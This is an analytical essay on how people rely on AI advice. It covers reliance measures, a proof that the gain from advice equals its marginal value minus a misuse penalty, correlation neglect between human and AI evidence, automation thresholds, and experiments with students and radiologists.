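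Combining the two errors into one score does not solve the problem. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of decisions that counted as appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often they followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

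### Advice from chatbots

These measures suit an AI that gives one answer to a question with one correct answer. But a chatbot may argue for two options, get most of a reply right, or influence how a user frames a problem several messages before she decides. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who accepts a chatbot's argument but rejects its recommendation has relied on it. The four outcomes don't determine the answer. Personal and moral questions may also have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out.

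Researchers can keep the old measures by restricting the questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Half of those answers were wrong, and participants could look things up elsewhere. They agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm manner. Because participants did not give their own answers before seeing the chatbot's, the experiment could not separate people whom the chatbot misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. The comparison between chatbots is still meaningful because participants were assigned to them at random.

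Yazan and colleagues' use of "under-reliance" is more doubtful. They apply it to participants who checked every answer because they thought the questions were too hard for the chatbot. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so checking everything was sensible, and someone who checks a correct answer and then accepts it has not rejected any advice.

For open-ended use, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a chatbot's text remains in a user's final draft, tracking its influence from one message to the next, and recording whether people open its sources. They also propose judging reliance by whether users achieve what they wanted, checking weeks later if necessary. Under this proposal, a person over-relies if she relies on the chatbot and does not get the outcome she wanted. This lets researchers study advice on questions with no correct answer, but judging by results is again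 a problem, because someone who follows sound career advice and joins a firm that unexpectedly collapses would count as having over-relied.

Another approach is to look for signs of over-reliance during the conversation. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links records of how people used a chatbot to measurements of their over-reliance, and identifies five behaviour patterns associated with it. Software might eventually use such patterns to warn users in time, but the patterns can be no more reliable than the measure of over-reliance used to find them. If that measure counts every accepted error as over-reliance, the software may warn people who have good reason to follow the advice.

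## Why the gain from advice and the harm from misusing it can rise together

The marginal value of advice and the cost of using it badly are both amounts of expected loss, so we can subtract one from the other. Amin and colleagues prove that the difference is the effect of the advice on the person's decisions:

loss of the person alone − loss of the person with advice = v(A | H) − misuse penalty

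The left side is the improvement from the advice, which is negative if she decides worse with it. On the right, v(A | H) is the marginal value of the advice, and the misuse penalty is the extra loss from not making the best use of all her evidence. Advice therefore does harm exactly when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

The theorem is useful because it gives a formula for the penalty. Without one, the penalty would just be whatever she lost by not deciding perfectly, and the equation would be true by definition. For a certain family of loss functions, the penalty depends only on how far her decisions are from the best ones. For squared loss, it is the average squared distance between the two.

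### The proof for squared loss

Suppose she has to estimate a quantity Y, such as the price at which a house will sell. Let m be the best estimate from H and A together, which is the mean of Y given both, and let d be the estimate she actually makes. Her error has two parts:

Y − d = (Y − m) + (m − d)

Nobody with her evidence could avoid the first part, while the second is her own mistake. Squaring both sides gives

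(Y − d)² = (Y − m)² + (m − d)² + 2(Y − m)(m − d)

Now take the average over all cases with the same H and A. Within that group m and d are constant, and Y − m averages zero because m is the mean. The last term therefore disappears, and

E[(Y − d)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − d)²]

The first term on the right is the lowest loss anyone could achieve with H and A. By definition, it is lower than the lowest loss with H alone by v(A | H). The second term is the misuse penalty. Subtracting the whole expression from the person's loss when deciding alone gives the theorem.

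*A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (2020) lists this split as the Pythagorean identity, since the squares add up as they do in a right-angled triangle. It holds for every Bregman loss. To construct one, take a curve φ that bends upwards everywhere and draw its tangent at the person's estimate, d. The loss when the true value is y is the height of the curve above that tangent at y:

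L(y, d) = φ(y) − φ(d) − φ′(d)(y − d)

If φ(x) = x², this is the squared loss (y − d)². Log loss is also a Bregman loss. The mean is the best estimate under any Bregman loss, which is why the last term disappears in the proof. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Bregman losses are the only loss functions under which reporting the mean is always optimal.

### Giving the advice a single weight

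An estate agent estimates house prices from what she can see, but she cannot see the state of the roof or the wiring. We measure prices in thousands of dollars and assume that the roof and the wiring each add an independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 30 to her estimate. Without advice, her expected loss is then 60.

An AI uses the same visible features and adds an adjustment based on noisy data about the roof. Without the roof data, it would show her own estimate, so she should expect that figure. The surprise, S, is the advice minus the figure she should have expected. If her estimate is 300 and the AI shows 310, the surprise is 10.

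She moves her estimate by wS, where w is the weight she gives to the surprise. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and a weight of 1 means adopting its figure. If e is the error in her original estimate, her new error is e − wS, and her expected loss is

E[e²] − 2w E[eS] + w²V

where V is the variance of the surprise. The expected loss is lowest at the weight w* = E[eS]/V. Replacing E[eS] with w*V and subtracting the new loss from the old one, E[e²], gives the net effect of the advice:

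net effect = Vw(2w* − w)

At the best weight, w*, the net effect equals w*²V, which is the marginal value. (With normal errors, no more complicated rule does better than a fixed weight.) The misuse penalty is the marginal value minus the net effect, which simplifies to (w − w*)²V.

The net effect is negative when w is more than twice w*. A positive weight below w* wastes some of the value of the advice but cannot make the agent worse off than she would be without it.

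In the example, the AI's roof data have an error variance of 70, so V = 30 + 70 = 100 and a typical surprise is about $10,000. Only 30% of the variance of the surprise comes from the roof itself, and the rest is noise, so w* = 0.3. The marginal value is 0.3² × 100 = 9.

| Weight given to the surprise | Misuse penalty | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | +5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | +9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +5 |
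| 0.6 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 16 | −7 |
| 1 | 49 | −40 |

Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 are equally far from the best weight, so they do equal harm. But someone who gives advice too little weight can at worst ignore it, which loses all of its marginal value and leaves her where she started. Giving it too much weight can lose far more than that.

### When better advice does more harm

Suppose the developers add equally noisy data about the wiring. The surprise now has two independent parts, so V doubles to 200. The roof and the wiring together account for 60 of this, so w* is still 0.3. The marginal value doubles from 9 to 18. If the agent's weight is 0.7, the penalty also doubles, from 16 to 32, and the net harm rises from 7 to 14. Her decisions are worse with the new version than with the old one, although the new version contains twice as much useful information. If her weight is 0.5, her net gain doubles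 from 5 to 10.

Amin and colleagues remark that people may misuse an AI more severely even though its marginal value is higher, but this does not always happen. Suppose a third version of the AI covers both the roof and the wiring with much cleaner data, so that the total error variance is 40 instead of 140. V is then 100 again, but w* is 0.6. If the agent keeps her weight at 0.7, the penalty is only 1.

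| What the AI adds | V | w* | Marginal value | Penalty at w = 0.7 | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy roof data | 100 | 0.3 | 9 | 16 | −7 |
| Noisy roof and wiring data | 200 | 0.3 | 18 | 32 | −14 |
| Clean roof and wiring data | 100 | 0.6 | 36 | 1 | +35 |

The second version gives the agent more news of the same quality, which leaves her as far from the best weight as before and makes the mistake more harmful. The third version gives her news that deserves more weight, and she was already giving it too much weight.

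The gain and the penalty also rise together if the weight she gives the advice is always the same multiple of the best weight. If w = kw*, the penalty is (k − 1)² times the marginal value, however good the AI is. When k is 1.5, she loses a quarter of the marginal value. When k is 3, the penalty is four times the marginal value, so every improvement in the AI makes her worse off.

Her trust may also grow faster than the AI improves. If an upgrade raises w* from 0.3 to 0.4 while V stays at 100, and the publicity around it raises her weight from 0.5 to 0.9, the marginal value rises from 9 to 16 but the penalty rises from 4 to 25. Her net gain of 5 becomes a net loss of 9. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues, which found that updates that make an AI more accurate can reduce the joint performance of the person and the AI because people come to over-rely on it.

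The effect of better advice therefore depends on how the person's response changes when the advice improves. Two theoretical results that seem to conflict differ on this point. In *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, Braghieri (2023) considers a fact with two possible values and a signal with two possible results, such as a test for a disease. He shows that a more informative signal makes a person better off if she knows which result points to which value and her beliefs after each result stay the same. For example, if she is convinced that a positive test means an 80% chance of disease, a better test brings the true figure closer to 80%.

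Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, instead assumes that the decision-maker's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct one, so it changes as the signal improves. He finds that for almost any such distortion, there is some decision in which she does better with a less informative signal than with a more informative one. The result covers most standard models of biased updating, but it does not show how common such decisions are.

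### Whether people adjust to the quality of a signal

Experiments on belief updating suggest that people adjust to the quality of a signal, but not enough. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People reacted too much to signals that were right less than 60% of the time and too little to signals that were right at least two-thirds of the time, with the switch at about 64%.

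Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to these responses in which the perceived strength of a signal is proportional to its true strength raised to the power 0.76. If the true strength doubles, people respond as if it had risen by about 70%. A power of 0 would mean that they ignored differences in strength, and a power of 1 would mean that they always gave signals the same multiple of the proper weight.

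People treated very weak signals as if they were about twice as strong as they were. Under squared loss, overreacting by a factor of two cancels the whole value of a signal. As signals got stronger, people overreacted less and then began to underreact, which wastes value but does no harm under squared loss. If people respond to AI advice in the same way, we would expect the harm to come mainly from weak advice and to shrink as AI systems improve.

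This may be too optimistic, because participants in the main treatment knew how strong each signal was, and users of an AI often do not. The pattern does not seem to depend on low stakes, however, since Augenblick and colleagues found a similar one in prices from sports betting and stock options. Beliefs in those markets moved too much when the outcome was far away and news was weak, and too little when the outcome was near and news was strong.

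### Yes-or-no decisions

The limit of twice the best weight applies to squared loss, and a smaller overreaction can do harm in other decisions. In an example from Whitmeyer, a person can either do nothing or take an action that pays 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false. Acting is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. She starts at 50%, and a favourable signal should raise her estimate to 56.25%, so she should still do nothing.

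If she overreacts and believes the probability is 62.5%, she acts and loses about 1.9 on average. Her belief has moved twice as far as it should, but any movement more than 1.6 times the correct one would have caused the same loss. The loss grows with the stakes, and Whitmeyer notes that for anyone who overreacts, there are decisions in which the harm has no upper limit.

Economists have known about this kind of harm since the 1990s. Morris and Shin, in *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty*, showed that a signal can have negative value for a person who misjudges how its results relate to the facts. Underreaction is safer, because a person whose belief always lies between her starting belief and the one the signal justifies never does worse on average with the signal than without it.

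A person who underreacts to a signal can still lose when the signal improves. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, the payoffs are the same, but the person moves her belief only half as far as she should. With one signal, she learns that the probability is either 0 or 75%. When it is 75%, she believes it is 62.5%, which is high enough for her to act. Her average payoff over all cases is 5. A more detailed signal splits the 75% cases into two equal groups, with probabilities of 62.5% and 87.5%. She should act in both groups, but in the first she believes the probability is only 56.25% and does nothing. Her average payoff falls to about 4.6, which is still better than the 0 she would get without a signal.

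### Counting errors

The penalty formula does not hold for losses outside the Bregman family. The most important of these is the plain error count, in which every wrong answer counts as 1. Suppose a radiologist departs from the best diagnosis in 10 scans out of 100, and that diagnosis had a 60% chance of being right each time. On average she gets 6 of those 10 scans wrong instead of 4, so her misuse adds 2 errors. The theorem's formula would give a penalty of 10, because her decision differs from the best one in 10 scans. The number of errors a departure adds on average depends on how much more likely the best decision was to be right than the one she made, which the two decisions alone do not show.

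House prices raise a similar problem if the agent cares about the absolute size of her error and not its square. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) notes that the best estimate is then the median, which can be well below the mean when a few houses sell for very high prices. An agent who reports the mean would incur a penalty under absolute error but not under squared error.

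Braghieri's version of the decomposition works for any decision problem. He measures the penalty as the extra expected loss from acting on the person's beliefs instead of the correct ones. This covers error counts, but the researcher has to know the correct probability in each case. For squared loss, the researcher needs only the best estimate and the person's own estimate.

### What the person would have done alone

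In the theorem, the "person alone" makes the best possible use of her own evidence. Real people do not, so a negative result does not always mean that advice left a particular person worse off. Suppose the estate agent overprices every house by 5 without realizing it, which raises her expected loss alone from 60 to 85. If she moves 70% of the way from her own figure to the first AI's, she also removes 70% of her overpricing, and her loss is about 69. This is 9 more than the lowest loss she could have achieved alone, but 16 less than the loss she would actually have had.

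Braghieri accounts for this effect by adding a term for the loss that the person's mistaken beliefs would have caused before she saw the signal. His example is a driver looking for the entrance to a German car park, where the right-hand gate is the entrance 80% of the time. A driver who knows this will choose correctly 80% of the time without reading the signs, so the signs can raise her success rate by only 20 percentage points. A British driver who expects the entrance to be on the left will be right only 20% of the time without the signs, so they raise her success rate by 80 points if she can read German. If she thinks that "Ausfahrt" (exit) means entrance, she will always choose the wrong gate, and the signs lower her success rate by 20 points.

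When a randomized experiment compares people with and without advice, the measured gain includes this corrective effect, which the marginal value v(A | H) excludes. A person can therefore misuse advice badly and still benefit from it if her own judgement was bad enough.

Other mistakes can make good advice harmful. Kornemann (2026), in *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners*, finds that any source of information can harm a person who misinterprets her other sources in certain ways. For example, an agent might overvalue new kitchens by 5 and undervalue gardens by 5, so that she prices a house with both correctly. Accurate advice about kitchens alone would then leave her price 5 too low. The theorem would count this as misuse of the advice, since the best use of it would also correct her mistake about gardens. But telling her to rely less on the AI would not address that mistake.

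The theorem also assumes that her own evidence, H, is the same with and without the advice. If she stops inspecting roofs because the AI has data on them, her evidence shrinks to some H′, and the equation needs another term:

improvement = v(A | H′) − misuse penalty − [v(H) − v(H′)]

The term in brackets is the value of the evidence she no longer collects. Chen and colleagues study this case by judging the final decision separately from the effort she saves. An evaluator who sees her work only with the AI may overestimate its contribution, because v(A | H′) includes anything the AI tells her about the roof that she would otherwise have found out herself.

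## Shared evidence counted twice

Suppose houses in a town sell for $300,000 on average, and an estate agent's inspection of one house suggests $400,000. If the inspection is as informative as the town average, her best estimate is halfway between the two, $350,000. She then asks an AI, which uses the same features she inspected and also arrives at $400,000. She has learned nothing new, so she should stay at $350,000. But if she treats the AI as an independent source, she will average one figure of $300,000 and two of $400,000, and move to about $367,000.

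Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher lists it among the biases found in people who work with AI.

Our examples of misuse so far have assumed that a person gives the advice some wrong weight. Amin and colleagues instead derive the wrong weight from correlation neglect. This lets them work out how the harm depends on the AI's quality and on how much of its evidence the person already has.

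### A pool of cues

In the model, all the evidence about an unknown quantity Y comes from a large pool of cues. If Y is the price of a house, the cues might include the state of the kitchen, the noise from the road and what the house next door sold for. Each cue equals the true value of Y plus an independent, normally distributed error. The agent and the AI each have some of the cues, and their sets may overlap a little or a lot. Each averages its own cues into a single figure, H for the agent and A for the AI.

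A cue is a feature that a person or model has detected in a source of data. A radiologist and an image classifier can have different cues from the same X-ray if the classifier responds to faint patterns that the radiologist does not notice.

Because the errors are independent, their precisions add. The precision of the agent's evidence, τH, and that of the AI's evidence, τA, are therefore proportional to the number of cues each has. A more capable AI is one with more cues. Before she looks at any cues, the agent also knows the general level of prices with precision τ0.

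We measure prices in units of $100,000 and set τ0 = 1, so prices in the town have a standard deviation of $100,000. The agent has 50 cues, each with a precision of 0.02, so τH = 1. Her expected loss without advice is 1/(τ0 + τH) = 0.5, which corresponds to a typical error of about $71,000.

The overlap coefficient, λ, is the fraction of the AI's cues that the agent also has. If the AI has 20 cues and the agent has 12 of them, λ is 0.6. When cues differ in precision, Amin and colleagues weight each cue by its precision, and the rest of the model is much the same.

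λ is the fraction of the AI's cues that the agent also has, so it does not measure how much of her knowledge the AI covers. In this example, the AI has only 12 of her 50 cues. The number of shared cues, λτA, cannot exceed τH, the number she has.

### The part of the advice that is new

The AI with 20 cues has 8 that the agent lacks, with a combined precision of 0.16. But she does not see those 8 cues separately. She sees A, the average of all 20, which Amin and colleagues split into two parts:

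A = λH + (1 − λ)Ã

The first part is what she could have predicted from her own evidence. The second contains Ã, the new information, whose errors are independent of hers. Its precision is

τ̃ = (1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH)

In the example this is about 0.075, less than half of the 0.16 that the new cues contain. The rest is lost because the model also reduces the agent's own evidence to an average. To isolate the 8 new cues, she would have to subtract the 12 shared ones from the AI's figure, but her own figure mixes those 12 with 38 others. The advice could be worth 0.037 to her if she saw the average of the 8 new cues on its own, but it is worth 0.018 as a single figure based on all 20.

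The marginal value of the advice is

v(A | H) = 1/(τ0 + τH) − 1/(τ0 + τH + τ̃)

Amin and colleagues prove that this value rises with the AI's precision and falls as the overlap grows. At a given overlap, the value always falls as the person's own evidence becomes more precise, unlike in the rare-disease example. A person who makes the best use of the advice never does worse than the AI alone.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also find that how much a person can gain depends heavily on the correlation between her errors and the AI's. They show that if the correlation is negative, so that the AI tends to guess too high when she guesses too low, some strategies guarantee her an improvement. The cue model excludes this case because a shared cue always pushes both errors in the same direction.

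### Whether overlap stays the same as AI improves

Amin and colleagues argue that λ depends mainly on the field of work and changes little between model generations. They divide the pool of cues into those the AI could use, such as written records, and those it cannot, such as some of what a person observes on the spot. As the AI improves, it picks up more of the cues it could use. If it picks them up at random, the share of its cues that the person already has will settle at her share of all the cues the AI could use.

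For example, suppose the AI can use 75 cues and the agent has 45 of them. An early version of the AI that uses 10 cues will share 6 with her on average, and a later version that uses 40 will share 24. The overlap is about 0.6 of the AI's cues in both cases, although with only 10 cues it could easily be 0.4 or 0.8 by chance.

The overlap would fall to 0.45 if an infrared camera gave the AI 25 cues that the agent does not have, because she would then have 45 of the 100 accessible cues. It would fall to 25/75, or one third, if she instead stopped checking 20 of the things the AI covers and spent the time on 20 things it cannot reach. Her own evidence would stay as precise as before.

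The argument's weak point is its assumption that the AI picks up cues at random. An early model might mostly use the best-documented facts, which experts are also most likely to know, and later models might add more obscure ones. In that case, the overlap would fall as AI improved. Training a model to imitate experts' judgements could instead increase the overlap.

Amin and colleagues do not measure overlap. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and estimates λ from records of people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The paper's preferred method gives an overlap of 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.127 for Llama. A second method, which infers overlap from how people responded to the advice, gives 0.478 for GPT-4o and 0.365 for Llama. The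 two methods rank the models' overlap with people in opposite order, and their estimates for GPT-4o differ by a factor of almost seven.

The preferred method also gives an overlap of about 0.20 for mathematics, 0.04 for physics and zero for moral reasoning, and the fields rank in the same order for both models. This fits the idea that overlap depends on the field. It does not show whether overlap is stable over time, because the two models come from different companies and are not successive versions of one system. Kong and colleagues also note that language models do not literally draw cues from a pool, so λ is best read as a summary of how closely the two sets of judgements move together.

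### The loss of a person who neglects correlation

In the model, a person with correlation neglect makes only one mistake. She knows how precise her evidence is and how precise the AI's is, but she believes that their errors are independent. She therefore weights each source by its precision:

estimate = (τ0μ0 + τH·H + τA·A) / T, where T = τ0 + τH + τA

Here μ0 is her prior estimate, such as the average price in the town. This rule moved the agent's estimate from $350,000 to $367,000.

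The error in her estimate is the same weighted average of the errors in the three sources. Her expected loss is the average of this error squared. A source with precision τ has an error variance of 1/τ and a weight of τ/T, so it contributes (τ/T)² × 1/τ = τ/T² to the expected loss. The three contributions add up to T/T², or 1/T.

If the errors really were independent, that would be the whole loss. But every shared cue puts the same error into both H and A. The covariance between their errors is λ/τH, which adds 2 × τH × τA × λ/τH = 2λτA to the numerator. Her expected loss is therefore

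1/T + 2λτA/T²

The first term is the loss the agent believes she has, and the second is the part she overlooks. Correlation neglect makes her overconfident as well as less accurate. If the AI has only the same 50 cues as she does, she thinks its advice has lowered her loss from 0.5 to 0.33, but her loss has risen to 0.56.

The second term includes the loss from double counting, but it also reflects that overlapping advice contains less new information, which is not due to any error. It therefore differs from the misuse penalty, which is her whole expected loss minus 1/(τ0 + τH + τ̃), the lowest loss possible with H and A.

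### When the advice helps

The advice helps if her loss with it is lower than her loss alone, 1/(τ0 + τH). Rearranging this inequality gives a simple condition:

τA > (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1)

If λ is less than 1/2, the right side is negative, so the advice helps however imprecise the AI is. If λ is greater than 1/2, the advice helps only if the AI's precision exceeds the threshold on the right, which rises with overlap.

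The cutoff is 1/2 because, under squared loss, advice starts to do harm when a person gives it more than twice the best weight. When the AI is very weak, only a share 1 − λ of the weight she gives it is justified, because she has already counted the rest of the evidence. With an overlap of λ = 0.6, the justified share is 0.4, so she moves towards the AI's figure 2.5 times as far as she should. This ratio falls as the AI improves and equals two at the threshold.

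We can use the same formula to calculate the most harm the mistake can do. With an overlap of 0.6, correlation neglect can raise a person's loss by at most about 0.8% of what it would be without advice. The maximum across all levels of overlap is 12.5%, which occurs when she already had every cue the AI has. If an experiment finds much more harm than this under squared loss, correlation neglect cannot be the only cause. For example, participants might also have overestimated the AI's accuracy.

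### When the AI alone does better

An AI deciding alone would combine its own cues with the prior and have an expected loss of 1/(τ0 + τA). This is lower than the loss of the person with advice when

2λτA(τ0 + τA) > τH(τ0 + τH + τA)

Solving for τA gives the automation threshold:

τauto = [τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH))] / 4λ

The threshold falls as overlap rises, because the person then has less to add to the AI's evidence and double counts more of it. With no overlap, there is no threshold. A person who treats the sources as independent is then right, and always improves on the AI.

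The easiest place to check whether complementarity is possible is the point where the AI is exactly as precise as the person, so that τA = τH and the two do equally well alone. If the advice helps her at that point, she does better with it than either of them does alone. If it does not, no AI at that level of overlap can produce complementarity, since any AI good enough to help her would do better still without her. Putting τA = τH into the condition for helpful advice gives the highest overlap at which complementarity is possible:

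λ̄ = 1/2 + τH / (2(τ0 + τH))

This is 0.75 for the estate agent. It would be close to 1/2 if she already knew almost everything from the general level of prices, and close to 1 if she knew almost nothing from it. The prior matters because double counting moves a person too far from it, which does more harm when the prior should get a lot of weight.

The yes-or-no version of the model fits this pattern. Kong and colleagues find that if both answers are equally likely at the start, complementarity disappears only when overlap reaches 1. If one answer is more likely, complementarity can disappear at a lower overlap.

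### The estate agent's results as the AI improves

The table shows how the estate agent fares as developers improve her AI from 10 cues to 75. We keep τ0 = τH = 1 and λ = 0.6. Her expected loss without advice is 0.5 throughout.

| AI's precision, τA | Cues shared / new | Marginal value | Misuse penalty | Net effect | Loss with advice | Loss of AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 / 4 | 0.0085 | 0.0126 | −0.0041 | 0.5041 | 0.8333 |
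| 0.4 | 12 / 8 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 | 0 | 0.5000 | 0.7143 |
| 0.8 | 24 / 16 | 0.0412 | 0.0208 | +0.0204 | 0.4796 | 0.5556 |
| 1.5 | 45 / 30 | 0.1034 | 0.0361 | +0.0673 | 0.4327 | 0.4000 |

The marginal value and the misuse penalty both rise in every row. The penalty is larger at first, so the advice harms the agent until the AI's precision reaches 0.4. After that the marginal value grows faster, and the agent gains more from each improvement. Above a precision of about 1.21, the AI does better alone than she does with its advice, although she still does much better with the advice than without it.

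In the first row, the advice does little harm. It raises the agent's typical error from $70,700 to $71,000. In the last row, the advice lowers her typical error to $65,800, but the AI alone would have a typical error of $63,200.

The agent makes the same mistake in every row, but it causes over-reliance in some cases and under-reliance in others. When the AI has a precision of 0.4, it should get 9% of the weight in her final estimate, but she gives it 17%. When it has a precision of 1.5, it should get 52%, but she gives it only 43%, and she gives her own inspection 29% when it should get 9%. At that precision the AI has 45 of her 50 cues, so her inspection adds very little to its figure, but she still treats the inspection as a separate source.

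A general warning against trusting AI would therefore help this agent while her AI is weak but harm her once it is strong. With an overlap of 0.6, the warning becomes harmful at a precision of 1.25, just above the point where the AI starts to do better alone. An evaluator who found under-reliance at that stage might conclude that the agent distrusts machines, even though she judges the AI's accuracy correctly and is wrong only about how much evidence they share.

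### Three patterns

Amin and colleagues describe three ways the best arrangement can change as an AI improves, depending on the overlap. We again use the agent's figures, τ0 = τH = 1.

When overlap is below 1/2, the advice helps even when the AI's precision is low, and the person with advice does best until the AI passes the automation threshold. With an overlap of 0.45, that threshold is a precision of about 1.55. Double counting reduces the benefit of the advice throughout, but never leaves the person worse off than she would be without it.

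When overlap is between 1/2 and 0.75, the agent does best alone if the AI's precision is low and with its advice if precision is intermediate. If precision is high, the AI does best alone. The table shows this pattern. The intermediate range narrows as overlap rises, because the AI must be more precise before it can help the agent but can replace her at a lower precision. The range is 0.4 to 1.21 when overlap is 0.6, and 0.68 to 1.10 when overlap is 0.67.

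When overlap is above 0.75, the middle stage disappears. The agent does best alone until the AI matches her precision, and after that the AI does best alone. Someone who tested only the person and AI together would conclude that the AI was useless when it might already be the better decision-maker.

At very high overlap, advice can harm the agent however good the AI is. With an overlap of 0.85, the AI would need a precision above 1.4 to help her. But 85% of its cues must be among her 50 cues, so it can have at most 58, and its precision must be below 1.2. Its advice can help her only if the overlap falls or she stops double counting.

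### Whether automation is unavoidable

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as AI becomes more capable, provided that people neglect correlation. If the person's evidence overlaps at all with the AI's, there is some finite precision beyond which the AI does better alone. But this does not show that an AI will reach that precision, or that people will keep neglecting correlation until then.

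In the model, an AI improves by using more of the cues within its reach, and it cannot improve further once it has used them all. For example, a different market might have 100 cues, each with a precision of 0.01, for a total precision of 1. The prior precision is also 1. An agent has 50 of the cues, and an AI can reach 20, 10 of which the agent also has. The overlap is 0.5, and the automation threshold is about 0.65, but the AI's precision can never exceed 0.2.

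With the best possible AI, the agent's expected loss is 0.657 if she sees its advice, 0.667 if she decides alone, and 0.833 if the AI decides alone. Giving her the advice is therefore permanently the best arrangement, even though she never stops double counting. The AI could pass the threshold only if it gained access to more than 65 of the 100 cues, with half of them still shared. Developers in this market would need new sources of data, not just a better model trained on the same data, before automation could be worthwhile.

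Automation becomes unavoidable in the model if the AI can use every cue the person has. Once the AI has used all the cues available to it, it has all of her evidence and usually more, so adding her own judgment counts her evidence twice and can only make the estimate worse. Kong and colleagues assume the AI can draw on the entire pool of cues, and in their version it always reaches the automation threshold before it runs out of cues.

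The claim is less surprising in this form, since few people would expect a person to improve on a machine that already has everything she knows. More interestingly, the AI can overtake the agent before it has all her cues. In the table, this happens when the AI has about 61 cues, including about 37 of the agent's 50. A perfect reasoner could use the agent's other 13 or so cues to improve on the AI's estimate, but the agent loses more accuracy by double counting the shared cues than she gains from the ones the AI lacks.

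The other assumption is that people never learn. Kong and colleagues find that the participants in their data took some account of overlap, so complete neglect is probably too pessimistic even before any learning. Amin and colleagues suggest that people who use an AI repeatedly might gradually discover how its evidence relates to their own, but leave this for future work.

The agent could avoid doing worse than the AI without understanding overlap. If she compared her past estimates and the AI's with the houses' eventual sale prices, she could notice that the AI was more accurate alone and start to ignore her own inspection. Her results would then match the AI's, and automation would save her time without making the estimates any more accurate.

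Beating the AI would be much harder. At a precision of 1.5, the AI alone has a loss of 0.400, and the lowest loss possible from combining its figure with the agent's is 0.397. The agent would have to eliminate about 90% of her misuse penalty to match the AI, and eliminating all of it would make her loss less than 1% lower than the AI's. A manager might then reasonably decide that training her to combine the two figures was not worth the cost.

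Learning also depends on feedback. An estate agent finds out within a few months what most houses sell for. A radiologist, who often has no definitive test to check her diagnosis against, could count the same evidence twice for years without finding out.

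## How much weight people really give to AI advice

In the cue model, the estate agent counts shared evidence twice but otherwise gives each source the right weight. In experiments, many people do count shared evidence twice, but people also often give an AI's evidence too little weight, which can partly cancel the harm from double counting.

### Double counting in the laboratory

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people, mostly University of Bonn students, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages (of A and B, A and C, and A and D). Since they knew A's estimate, they could work out the other three, so both groups had the same information and should have given the same answers.

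In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw A's estimate of 12 and its average with each of the other three, which gave 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging these as if they were independent gives 9.88, because A's high number is part of all four. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The true number was 10, so double counting happened to bring people closer to it in this task. Over the whole experiment, however, double counting lowered earnings. People who saw the averages earned about €2.70 less for accuracy, almost half of what participants typically earned for it.

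Enke and Zimmermann score each person from 0 (fully corrects for the repetition) to 1 (ignores it). The median score was 0.68 in the group that saw averages and 0.05 in the other group. Most people corrected either almost completely or hardly at all. Tripling the payment made participants spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the bias.

The bias essentially disappeared when there were only two computers and one average. A weaker bias returned when participants had to do the same arithmetic but saw more messages. When participants saw both kinds of display, with and without the averaging, the vast majority answered correctly. Most could evidently do the calculation but had not noticed they needed to.

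A doctor with one AI also has only two opinions to combine, but this may be less reassuring than it seems, because doctors rarely know which features of an image an AI has used. The participants in Bonn knew exactly how the computers produced each number, and had to pass a quiz on it before they could start.

### Radiologists with an AI

Agarwal and colleagues looked for similar mistakes in radiologists. They released their study in July 2023 and a revised version in August 2026. The AI they tested dates from 2019, so the results may not describe how radiologists use current systems.

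Most of the 227 radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients with and without the AI and the clinical history, waiting at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's estimates. A further 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how each radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed.

The radiologists took the AI's advice into account, even though it did not improve their results on average. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between its estimates and theirs by 18%. The clinical history, by contrast, improved their results, reducing their average deviation from the expert panel by 4%. The AI's advice helped when it gave a condition a very low probability, which offset the harm from its middling estimates. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who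 were already confident that the patient did not have the condition.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate + d × log odds from her own reading

A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that is correct given what she has already seen. In the best-fitting version, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88, and radiologists use the likelihood ratio that would be correct if they had seen nothing beforehand. With b = 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8.

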